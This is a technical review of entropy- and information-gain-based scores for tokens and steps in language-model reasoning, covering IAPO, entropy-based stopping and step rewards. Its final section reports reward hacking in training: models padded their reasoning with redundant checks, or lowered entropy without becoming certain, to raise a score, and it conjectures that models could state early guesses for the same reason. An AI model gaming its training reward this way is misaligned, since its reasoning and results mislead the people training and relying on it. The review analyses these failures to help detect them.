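Forced answers and probes broadly agree here. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, both could identify the final answer long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond's harder science questions, all three improved more nearly together. This agreement is good evidence that forced answers measure something real in large reasoning models. But the values are averages over many questions and over 5% stretches of the reasoning, so they don't validate any single token's score.

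Simpler probes that read a single token's activations performed near chance, so Boppana and colleagues had to let the probe combine many tokens. They suggest that a single token's activations are unlikely to hold the answer consistently throughout a long chain. The probe results are therefore some evidence against looking for the answer at one position.

Words that signal a change of mind were also hard to tie to a particular moment, although reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking were more than twice as common per step in solutions where the probe was less than fully confident. Within a window of ten steps, reconsiderations in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU solutions were twice as common after a shift in the probe's prediction as elsewhere, but those in its GPQA-Diamond solutions were not. For GPT-OSS, such words tended to come before the shift. If "wait" sometimes follows the change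 it seems to mark, a low token score for it is correct in those cases.

Ton and colleagues' method uses text instead of activations. According to Wang and colleagues, it trains a separate language model to predict the answer from the reasoning so far. Because this model is trained on unfinished reasoning, it should handle a prefix that breaks off early better than a model that has never had to answer from one. It is also trained to predict the correct answer, so it is penalized for confidence in a wrong one. This makes the method a closer match to usable information than answer entropy is. However, it measures what the separate model has learned to extract. After training on thousands of similar problems, that model may recognize a promising approach from the word "Factor" alone, while the model that wrote the word may not have been able to predict the result from it.

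### Hidden states and the word "Wait"

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the informative moments in reasoning occur at words like "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", and hardly ever at numbers. This seems to conflict with scores based on forced answers.

The researchers took the model's internal state at each token and a second state obtained by feeding the correct answer into the same model. They measured the statistical dependence between the two with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is large when cases that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in the other. HSIC was low and steady for most tokens, with sudden peaks at between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens across six reasoning models. Related models without reasoning training had weaker peaks.

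Qian and colleagues compute their measure from the model's state just before it writes a token, and label each peak with the word that this state makes most probable. A peak labelled "Wait" therefore describes the model before it has written "Wait", whereas a token score compares the model before and after the word. Such words often open a sentence, so the peak may belong to the end of the previous sentence, where the model might be summarizing what it has just worked out.

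HSIC also ignores what earlier tokens already provided. Qian and colleagues prove that a model's error rate is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[H(Y) - \sum_{t} I(Y; h_t \mid h_1, \dots, h_{t-1})\Big],$$

where $h_t$ is the state at token $t$ and $Y$ is the correct answer. They suggest that the peaks help to lower this bound. But each term in the sum counts only what a state adds to all the earlier ones, while the measured peaks include repeated information. Ten peaks that each reflect the same partial result could add no more to the sum than one.

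Their average solution lengths fall between 490 and 512 tokens, with one model at exactly 512, so they probably stopped generation at 512 tokens. Reasoning models often need thousands of tokens for competition problems, so the peaks may reflect the start of the reasoning more than its end.

Unlike He and colleagues, Qian and colleagues ran an intervention. They stopped the model from writing the peak words by setting their probability to zero during generation, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell substantially. Suppressing the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, made little difference. But this control may be too weak, because if the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, most would rarely appear in a solution anyway. Suppressing other words as common as "So" would be a fairer comparison.

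Even so, the result fits the distinction between an approach and an answer. "Wait" can lead a model to find an error 200 tokens later, in which case banning the word would lower accuracy. Its token score could still be zero or negative, because the error is still there when the model writes "wait".

### Writing a result and finding it

Token scores are also too high for tokens that state a result. Once "408" is in the text, a model forced to answer immediately can copy it. The forced answers then agree, so entropy drops, and the scores attribute the whole drop to "408" even if the earlier lines that made the addition possible contributed to it.

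*The Last Word Often Wins* shows how strong this copying is. It gave models finished solutions to GSM8K problems that ended with the line "The answer is X", and independently varied whether the reasoning and the last line were correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, in brackets, the percentage that repeated the wrong last line.

| Reasoning | Last line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
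|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 100 | 100 |
| wrong | correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| correct | wrong | 40 (56) | 35.3 (64.7) |
| wrong | wrong | 2 (95) | 4.7 (92) |

Errors in the reasoning hardly mattered when the last line was correct, but when the last line was wrong, correct reasoning prevented a wrong answer at most about 40% of the time. Forcing an answer puts the model in a similar position, since it must answer from the existing text without further work.

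Larger models seem to copy less. Given correct reasoning and a wrong last line, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer every time and Mistral-7B 98% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 1%. The last line was more strongly worded for the two smaller models, which may explain some of the difference. All four are general-purpose models, but reasoning training doesn't seem to prevent copying, since most forced answers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment repeated the planted wrong answer.

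The same experiments also show that a token can control the answer and still score close to 0. *The Last Word Often Wins* removed the line "The answer is X" and left the rest of the solution intact, and Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 96%, against 97% with the line. The tokens in a correct last line would therefore score close to 0, because the score measures how much a token adds to the text before it. But when the paper replaced the line with a wrong one, accuracy fell to 40%, so the model may rely on a token far more than the token adds.

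The line is redundant because the calculation before it usually ends with the same number. The credit goes to the first place where the model can read off the result, and later copies get none. This is reasonable for finding where the answer became available, but it can make it look as if only one number in the chain contributed to the answer, as in the earlier example of adding up three amounts.

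Editing a written number can test whether the model copies it into its forced answer. If a high-scoring token is "408", one can replace it with "418" and force an answer again. If the model now answers 418, its forced answer depends more on the written number than on the lines that led to 408. If it still answers 408, those lines were enough, or the model recomputed the product.

### Confident errors

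Answer entropy falls whenever a model settles on an answer, including a wrong one. Suppose 60% of a model's forced answers are correct at one point and 10% are correct later, and the rest are always the same wrong answer. The entropy falls from 0.971 bits to 0.469, so the token scores in between add up to half a bit of apparent progress. The log-probability of the correct answer falls by 2.58 bits over the same tokens.

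This may have happened on the GPQA-Diamond questions where Wang and colleagues saw entropy level off only after accuracy peaked. A positive total over the later part of such a chain would mean that the model's answers increasingly agreed with each other but were less often correct.

When a model can't solve a question, entropy that never stabilizes accurately shows that the model is unsure. Wang and colleagues' stopping rule waits for entropy to settle, so it used its whole token budget on many of these questions. For this reason, they reported GPQA-Diamond results only for questions that the model eventually answered correctly more than 80% of the time. The published GPQA-Diamond curves are therefore a poor guide to how entropy behaves when one doesn't know in advance whether the model can solve a question.

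Scores from an unsolvable question can still look meaningful, because every chain has ten highest-scoring tokens, even if its entropy only rose and fell and ended where it began. A ranking within one chain doesn't show whether entropy fell overall, so it should be reported with the total drop in entropy.

The forecasting study has the clearest numbers on confident errors. It divided its questions into thirds by the entropy of the answers the model was forced to give before reasoning.

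| Entropy before reasoning | Correct when forced (%) | Correct after reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| lowest third | 54 | 56 |
| middle third | 35 | 39 |
| highest third | 9 | 13 |

Entropy is informative, since the model was right about four times as often on the third of questions with the lowest entropy as on the third with the highest. But in the lowest third, where the model was nearly certain before it began reasoning, it was still wrong 44% of the time afterward. Token scores are of little use on these questions because there is almost no entropy left to remove. The scores stay near 0 whether the chain confirms a correct forecast or a mistaken one.

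One should report the log-probability of the correct answer alongside the entropy when that answer is known. If it isn't known, one can't tell from forced answers alone whether the model has solved the problem or is confidently wrong.

### Checking the scores on a new model

Validating token scores takes far less computation than resampling every token, because it requires only a sample of sentences. A reasonable procedure for a new model is as follows.

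1. **Pick suitable questions.** Take about 20 questions with known answers that the model solves sometimes but not always, and sample one chain for each, whether it ends correctly or not. *The Last Word Often Wins* recommends first asking each question without any reasoning. If the model already answers correctly, the chain can't show which tokens helped.
2. **Score whole sentences.** After checking that the postfix produces immediate answers, compute the drop in answer entropy across each sentence with at least two postfixes, along with the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. Set aside sentences on which the postfixes disagree about the sign.
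3. **Choose a matched comparison.** From each chain, take the ten highest-scoring sentences and ten others of similar length and position. Match them on whether they contain a number, so that the scores have to do better than a rule that simply picks out numbers.
4. **Resample.** Let the model continue 128 times from just before and just after each sentence, and compare how much the chance of success changes in the two groups. Count falls as well as rises, because a sentence can matter by leading the model astray. With continuations of 1,000 tokens, this takes about 100 million tokens for all 20 chains, less than half of what it would cost to resample a single 2,000-token chain from every position.
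5. **Delete.** Remove each chosen sentence, along with any later statement of the final answer, and force an answer at the end of the chain. This can reveal necessary calculations that resampling misses because the model would reliably redo them.
6. **Edit the results.** Change the numbers in the high-scoring sentences and see whether the forced answers follow. Then let the model reason on from the edited text, to find out whether it would have caught the error.

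If the high-scoring sentences pass the deletion test but do no better than the others under resampling, the scores identify calculations but miss choices of approach. They may still be useful for deciding what to keep in a finished chain, but are questionable for assigning credit in training.

The check has to be repeated for each model family. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested whether signals based on token probabilities rose with accuracy across four models. Every measure of absolute confidence or next-token entropy reversed direction at the smallest model, which the paper attributes to a difference in calibration between the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. This evidence is limited because it covers only four models and the signals come from the reasoning text rather than from forced answers. But a score of 0.3 bits could easily be large for one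 model and ordinary for another, so a threshold chosen on one family needs to be tested again on the next.

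## Using the scores to shorten reasoning

Researchers have used answer entropy to shorten reasoning in two ways. IAPO, a training method from He and colleagues, gives more credit to tokens with high scores. Wang and colleagues stop the reasoning once the entropy settles, without retraining the model. Both approaches have produced shorter reasoning, but it is less clear that the token scores caused the reduction in IAPO.

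### How IAPO assigns credit

IAPO builds on GRPO, which gives every token in a completion the same credit. In these experiments, each group has eight completions, and a correct one earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. A completion's credit, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. Training makes every token in a completion more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within limits on how much the model can change.

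IAPO adds two terms that differ from token to token. For token $t$ of completion $i$, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \text{norm}(r_i) + \alpha\,\text{norm}(s_{i,t}) + \beta\,\text{norm}(c_{i,t}),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward, $s_{i,t}$ the token score and $c_{i,t}$ an exploration term. "Norm" is the same rescaling, within the group for rewards and within the completion for the other two terms. Because the normalized scores sum to zero in every completion, they move credit between its tokens without changing the total.

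The score is usable for this training because it depends on which token the model actually writes, unlike the conditional mutual information it is supposed to estimate. Conditional mutual information has one value per position, so training with it would give every token the model might write there the same credit. The model would then have no reason to prefer one token over another, apart from small side effects of the normalization.

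The exploration term has a similar problem. As defined, $c_{i,t}$ is the probability the model gave to the token, with a minus sign if the completion is wrong. He and colleagues show that this makes the model's choices less varied after correct completions and more varied after wrong ones. But according to an appendix, they replaced the probability with the entropy of the next-token distribution in their experiments. That entropy is also the same whichever token the model generates at a position, so their analysis doesn't cover the version they trained. In practice, the term probably strengthens the correctness reward at positions where the entropy was high and weakens it elsewhere.

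The score term also doesn't depend on whether the completion is correct. Suppose one token in a 100-token completion accounts for the whole drop in answer entropy and the other 99 score 0. That token's normalized score is 9.95. With $\alpha = 1$, its advantage in one of the wrong completions above is $-1.73 + 9.95 = 8.22$, leaving out the exploration term, so training would strongly reinforce the token that settled the model on a wrong answer. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the advantage is $-1.63$, so training would discourage the token, but the score loses most of its influence.

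He and colleagues tried values of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-2}$ and 1 for both weights and reported the best configuration for each model and dataset. In one test with the smallest model, completions got steadily shorter as $\alpha$ rose to $10^{-2}$. Part of that trend is hard to attribute to the scores, because at $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ a typical score changes the advantage by about 0.0001, while the reward term is usually around 1. Differences between the two lowest settings may therefore be mostly chance variation between training runs. Raising $\beta$ in the same test improved accuracy but made completions much longer.

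### Results on mathematics problems

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, MATH-500 and DAPO-Math-17k, which has longer solutions. For MATH-500, training made 152 passes through 400 problems, leaving about 100 for testing. The DAPO-Math-17k test set had 50 problems.

The four comparison methods shorten reasoning without looking at what it contributes to the answer:

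- DAPO gives no credit to overlong completions.
- GFPO samples extra completions and learns only from the shortest.
- S-GRPO gives no credit to tokens beyond a certain position.
- GTPO rewards tokens with high next-token entropy in correct completions and penalizes those with low entropy in wrong ones.

Plain GRPO was not among them, although it is the method that the paper's length theorem compares with IAPO.

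He and colleagues report the average completion length and Pass@k, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in $k$ attempts. For two of the datasets, the table compares each model before and after IAPO training, with $k = 16$.

| Dataset and model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Pass@16 before (%) | Pass@16 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 148 | 150 | 42.6 | 85.2 |
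| GSM8K, 1.5B | 153 | 163 | 81.6 | 95.1 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 157 | 84 | 97.9 | 97.4 |
| MATH-500, 0.5B | 253 | 164 | 32.0 | 51.2 |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 297 | 265 | 51.5 | 71.7 |
| MATH-500, 7B | 341 | 303 | 67.3 | 77.4 |

The paper's headline figure, a 47% reduction in length, comes from the 7B model on GSM8K. Its completions there were also 43% shorter than those from the best comparison method. But on the same benchmark, the 0.5B model's completions stayed about the same length and the 1.5B model's grew by 7%. On MATH-500, the 7B model's completions shrank by 11%.

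Pass@16 also hides a loss of accuracy. A model that solves a question in only a quarter of its attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, but only a 44% chance in two. With two attempts, the IAPO-trained 7B model solved 91.8% of GSM8K questions, fewer than any of the four comparison methods. DAPO solved 94.3%, so IAPO left about 44% more questions unsolved. Most users ask a question once, so the claim that IAPO halves the reasoning length without sacrificing accuracy is overstated.

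The main measure of efficiency is Pass@k divided by length. He and colleagues say IAPO ranks first or second on it in every setting, but their results include exceptions. For the 0.5B model on MATH-500 with 16 attempts, S-GRPO and GFPO both scored higher on this measure. IAPO solved more problems than S-GRPO, 51.2% against 46.8%, but its completions averaged 164 tokens and S-GRPO's averaged 103.

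Dividing by length can also make a model that has nearly stopped reasoning look excellent. On DAPO-Math-17k, IAPO and three of the other methods cut the 0.5B model's completions from 375 tokens to between 16 and 18, barely enough to state an answer. Pass@16 still rose from 8.7% to between 14% and 21%, so the original model's reasoning evidently helped it little on these problems. By this ratio, GFPO's 0.5B model was 13 times as efficient as its 7B model, even though the 7B model solved nearly twice as many problems. The paper's formal goal includes a minimum accuracy to exclude such cases, but the ratio does not. IAPO shortened the 7B model's completions on this dataset by less than 5%, to about 429 tokens.

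The way He and colleagues chose which saved version of a model to report makes the results look even better. Among the versions with the highest validation reward, they picked the one with the highest ratio in the evaluation itself. Noise in that evaluation therefore tends to inflate the reported ratio, particularly with 50 test problems, where each problem changes accuracy by two percentage points.

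They also trained the 0.5B model on CommonsenseQA, where the answers are option letters, so the first-token readout should work properly. IAPO reached 80.0% Pass@16, against 75.6% for S-GRPO. It had the best token efficiency according to the main text, but ranked second to GFPO in the appendix. Every accuracy in the appendix's table is consistent with three runs on just 15 questions. If so, IAPO's lead over S-GRPO is less than one question per run.

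### What the ablation shows

To test whether the scores matter, He and colleagues trained two altered versions of IAPO on the 0.5B model, one without the score term and one that replaced the score with the drop in next-token entropy, which needs no forced answer. With 32 attempts, full IAPO had the highest ratio of accuracy to length, followed by the next-token entropy version and then the version without a score.

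This is the most relevant experiment in the paper, and it supports using forced answers over next-token entropy. However, the ratio doesn't show whether the score made the model more accurate or only shortened its reasoning, and the test covers only the smallest model. He and colleagues take the second-place result as evidence that conditional mutual information is promising. But a drop in next-token entropy doesn't measure information about the answer, so the result instead suggests that almost any score of this kind would provide some of the benefit.

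A better control would shuffle the scores among the tokens of each completion. Their average and spread would stay the same, so if the shuffled scores shortened reasoning as much as the real ones, the real scores would not be identifying useful tokens. Shuffling only among tokens in the same part of the completion would also test whether the scores work mainly by favouring certain positions.

### Must the method shorten reasoning?

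He and colleagues offer a proof that IAPO produces shorter completions than GRPO. The first part holds up. If $L(o)$ is the length of a completion $o$, then for a small training step of size $\eta$,

$$L_{\text{IAPO}} - L_{\text{GRPO}} \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}\big(L(o), S(o)\big),$$

where the two lengths on the left are averages after training and $S(o)$ is the rate at which the score term raises the log-probability of $o$. In words, average length falls if the score term favours short completions over long ones. (The proof leaves out the exploration term.)

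According to a corollary, the covariance is negative if longer completions contain more uninformative tokens. Its proof includes the claim that a longer completion of the same quality has a smaller total of normalized scores. That can't be right, because the total is zero for every completion. $S(o)$ isn't that total anyway, since it also depends on how changing one token's probability affects the others.

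The corollary's conclusion can also fail. Suppose a model always writes the same three tokens, and the third settles the correct answer. The model then either stops immediately or writes some redundant checking before it stops. Both completions are correct, so their reward terms are equal.

| Completion | Token scores | Normalized score of the third token | Normalized score of each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
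| stops at the fourth token | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| stops at the eighth token | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

The model chooses only the fourth token. Stopping gets −0.58 and continuing gets −0.38, so training makes stopping less likely and the average completion longer. Dividing each completion's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, narrows the gap but leaves continuing ahead, at −0.05 against −0.14. Continuing does better because the redundant tokens lower the long completion's average score, so a token that scores 0 is penalized less there. Stopping also gets no credit for avoiding useless tokens, since each token is credited only with its own score.

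The score term is more likely to remove padding that comes before the answer is settled. If one completion opens by restating the question and another opens with a useful calculation, the first word of the restatement tends to get less credit than the first word of the calculation. The paper's examples fit this. In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the task is to find the total. The model trained with IAPO starts with "2 divided by 2 is 1" and finishes in 15 words. The other models use between 51 and 105 words, partly because they restate the question or explain what they are about to do.

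Proving the claim would require showing that this effect outweighs the push towards longer endings. One test would be to take a small training step with only the score term and compare how much the log-probabilities of short and long correct completions change. If the short ones gain more across many questions, the covariance is negative for that model, which is all the theorem requires.

### Stopping once entropy settles

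Wang and colleagues need no training, because their method simply ends the reasoning when first-token entropy stops changing much. After each line, a program measures the entropy $H$ and updates a running average $M$ and a running variance $V$:

$$M \leftarrow (1-a)M + aH, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-a)V + a(H - M)^2.$$

The weight $a$ determines how quickly old measurements lose influence. With $a = 0.2$, the variance reflects roughly the last five lines. The program corrects the variance for starting at zero. When the corrected value falls below a threshold $\delta$, the program inserts the end-of-thinking token and the model answers.

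Using the variance avoids having to decide how low the entropy should be, which could differ between models and questions. It also makes the rule slow to react. Even if the entropy became constant, $V$ would shrink by only a fifth per line, so getting from 0.1 to 0.001 would take at least 21 more lines. A looser threshold reduces that delay but risks stopping when the entropy is only briefly stable. A model that steadily gave two answers similar probabilities would also meet the criterion.

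On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the rule used 12–22% fewer tokens than giving every question the same budget, with no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues simulated this by generating one long chain per question and working out where each threshold would have cut it. This is a reasonable way to compare rules, since all of them are applied to the same text. But the comparison covers a range of thresholds, and anyone using the rule has to choose one in advance. The variance rule worked well for values of $a$ above 0.1, so that setting at least needs little tuning.

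The saving disappeared on the full GPQA-Diamond set, because the rule used the whole budget on questions the model couldn't solve and stopped too late, or not at all, on those where accuracy declined. Wang and colleagues say a fixed budget is better for both kinds of question. They suggest adding a second rule that stops reasoning when the variance falls too slowly, and say a follow-up study has shown this is feasible. Such a rule will make some mistakes, because a model making slow progress can look the same as one that is stuck.

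A trained classifier can react faster. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find where each of thousands of finished chains first reached its final answer, right or wrong. They then trained a small network to recognize that point from the reasoning model's internal activations. At every token, the network predicts whether the answer has appeared, and it stops the reasoning when most of the last ten predictions are positive. This shortened reasoning by 14–55% on average across four sets of mathematics, science and coding problems.

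That range isn't directly comparable with 12–22%, because Nagle and colleagues used different models and measured savings against the model's full reasoning. Their method also needs access to activations and training data for each model, whereas the entropy rule works with a small proxy and no training. The classifier is meant to detect the point where the answer appears, which may come some time after the model could have given it if forced to answer.

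### Rewarding whole steps

Other methods published in 2026 use information gain to reward reasoning steps, which avoids much of the noise in token scores. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first tested how well a single step's gain predicts whether the step is correct. It used solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step, and a separate model to measure the entropy along the correct answer, as Guo did. The drop in entropy was a poor predictor. For four models, the chance that a correct step scored higher than a wrong one was between 52% and 67%, where guessing would give 50%.

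The entropy curve of a whole solution was more useful, so Wei and colleagues based their reward on its shape. For a solution with $T$ steps, the reward averages two quantities:

$$R_{\text{area}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T H_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad R_{\text{steps}} = \frac{\text{number of steps where entropy falls}}{T}.$$

The first is high if entropy is low for most of the solution, and the second is high if entropy falls steadily. They multiply the result by a factor that favours shorter solutions and give no reward for wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy and length over four sets of mathematics problems.

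| Reward used in training | Distilled 1.5B model: accuracy (%) | Tokens | Qwen3-0.6B: accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no further training | 61.5 | 9,217 | 49.5 | 8,291 |
| correctness | 63.9 | 7,248 | 51.9 | 8,819 |
| correctness and length | 60.9 | 7,436 | 48.3 | 6,956 |
| InfoDensity | 64.0 | 6,443 | 49.2 | 6,014 |

InfoDensity was more accurate and produced shorter solutions than the length reward alone for both models. This comparison is better evidence for an entropy-based reward than IAPO's ablation, because it reports accuracy and length separately and the length factor is the same in both rows. The gain over the correctness reward is less clear. The 1.5B model used 11% fewer tokens at the same accuracy, but the 0.6B model lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. PEAR, a different method that uses the entropy of the model's own text, produced slightly shorter solutions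 than InfoDensity for the 1.5B model but was less accurate.

Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, use a measure that distinguishes progress towards the correct answer from progress towards a wrong one. They sample many answers to a question and sort them into correct ones, $C$, and wrong ones, $W$. After step $i$, they compute

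$$N_i = \max_{y \in C} \log p_i(y) - \max_{y \in W} \log p_i(y),$$

where $p_i(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ given the reasoning so far. The net gain is $N_i - N_0$. A model that grows confident in a wrong answer gets a negative gain, whereas its answer entropy would simply fall.

Steps whose gain exceeds a threshold are labelled good, and these labels are used to train a second model that picks the best of several solutions. The solutions it picked were correct 62.3% of the time on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 60.3% when the labels were based only on the probability of one reference answer and 52.2% when taking the most common answer. The largest improvement over the reference-answer labels was on biomedical questions, where accuracy rose from 49.0% to 57.7%. Accuracy also improved more on average for code than for mathematics, probably because a correct program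 can differ from the reference in many places. But a model trained only to judge whole solutions reached 62.1%, so labelling individual steps added very little on average.

Royer and colleagues didn't use their measure to train a reasoning model, and it would need changing before it could shorten reasoning. It always measures the gain from the start, so a redundant step near the end of a good solution gets the same high value as the step before it. Using the difference between successive values, $N_i - N_{i-1}$, would give that step a score close to 0. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does roughly this. It measures how much each step increases the log-probability of the correct answer and uses this to divide a length penalty among the steps.

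*IG-Search* (2026) has a useful control that token scores lack. It trains models that look up documents, and rewards a search by how much more confident the model is in the correct answer with the retrieved documents than with random ones. The paper says this reward isn't Shannon information gain. Comparing against random documents removes any change in confidence that would have happened whatever the model had read. Comparing a reasoning step with other plausible sentences could similarly separate the step's contribution from drift, the change in entropy that happens whichever token comes next.

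Another way to reduce noise is to reward the expected gain instead of the realized gain. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared the two in games where a model asks questions to identify a hidden animal. The model solved 43.3% of games when rewarded for the expected gain, averaged over the possible replies, and 34.0% when rewarded for the realized gain. Rewarding the expected gain also worked better for plants and countries, but worse for celebrities (17.3% against 23.3%). Applying this to reasoning would require averaging over what might follow a token, because an average over the tokens that could have replaced it is the same for every option. That would require sampling continuations, which is the computation that forced answers are meant to avoid.

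### How training can distort the score

A model trained to increase a score may learn to do so without reasoning better. Wei and colleagues saw this when they trained the 1.5B model with each half of their reward separately. With only the area term, the model learned to commit to a solution early and fill the rest of its reasoning with repeated calculations, introduced by phrases such as "let me double-check". Accuracy collapsed within 20 training steps. With only the term for steady progress, the model made many small reductions in entropy without becoming certain, and accuracy fell to about 70%.

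The first failure follows from the formula. If entropy starts at 3 bits and falls to 2, 1.5, 1 and 0 bits over four steps, the area term is 0.625. Adding nine redundant steps at 0 bits would raise it to 0.885, because a larger share of the solution would have low entropy. Combining the two terms prevented the collapse, because redundant steps don't reduce entropy further and so lower the score for steady progress.

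This trick wouldn't work on the sum of a completion's token scores. That sum is the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end, so it doesn't depend on when the entropy falls or how long the model continues afterwards. IAPO's normalization removes even that total, so any distortion would have to come from how credit is divided among the tokens.

The most obvious risk is that a model learns to state an answer too soon. Forced answers tend to copy a number already in the text, so writing a guess could sharply reduce entropy and earn a high score, even in a wrong completion. The reward for correctness would discourage this if guessing made the model less accurate, but only weakly on problems the model rarely solves anyway. This is conjecture. The 17-token completions on DAPO-Math-17k look like an example, but three methods that don't use token scores produced completions just as short.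 The 7B model's lower Pass@2 on GSM8K could mean that it stopped doing some useful checking, or simply that shorter solutions make slips more likely.

Training may also change the forced answers. IAPO computes its scores with the model it is training, so the same sentence can get a different score later in training even if it is just as useful. Wei and colleagues avoid this by measuring entropy with a fixed outside model, but their method then rewards text that helps the outside model, which may not help the model being trained.

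Penalizing low information gain can also discourage filler that other rewards encourage. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded small reasoning models for sentences that agreed with a source text. The models began writing accurate sentences that added nothing, so the method now also penalizes steps without information gain.

One could check for distortion in IAPO by also scoring the trained model's reasoning with a copy of the model saved before training. If the trained model's scores rise but the copy's do not, training has probably changed how the model answers when interrupted. If both rise, one would still need to resample from before and after the high-scoring sentences, because an early guess would score highly under both models without improving the chance of a correct answer.
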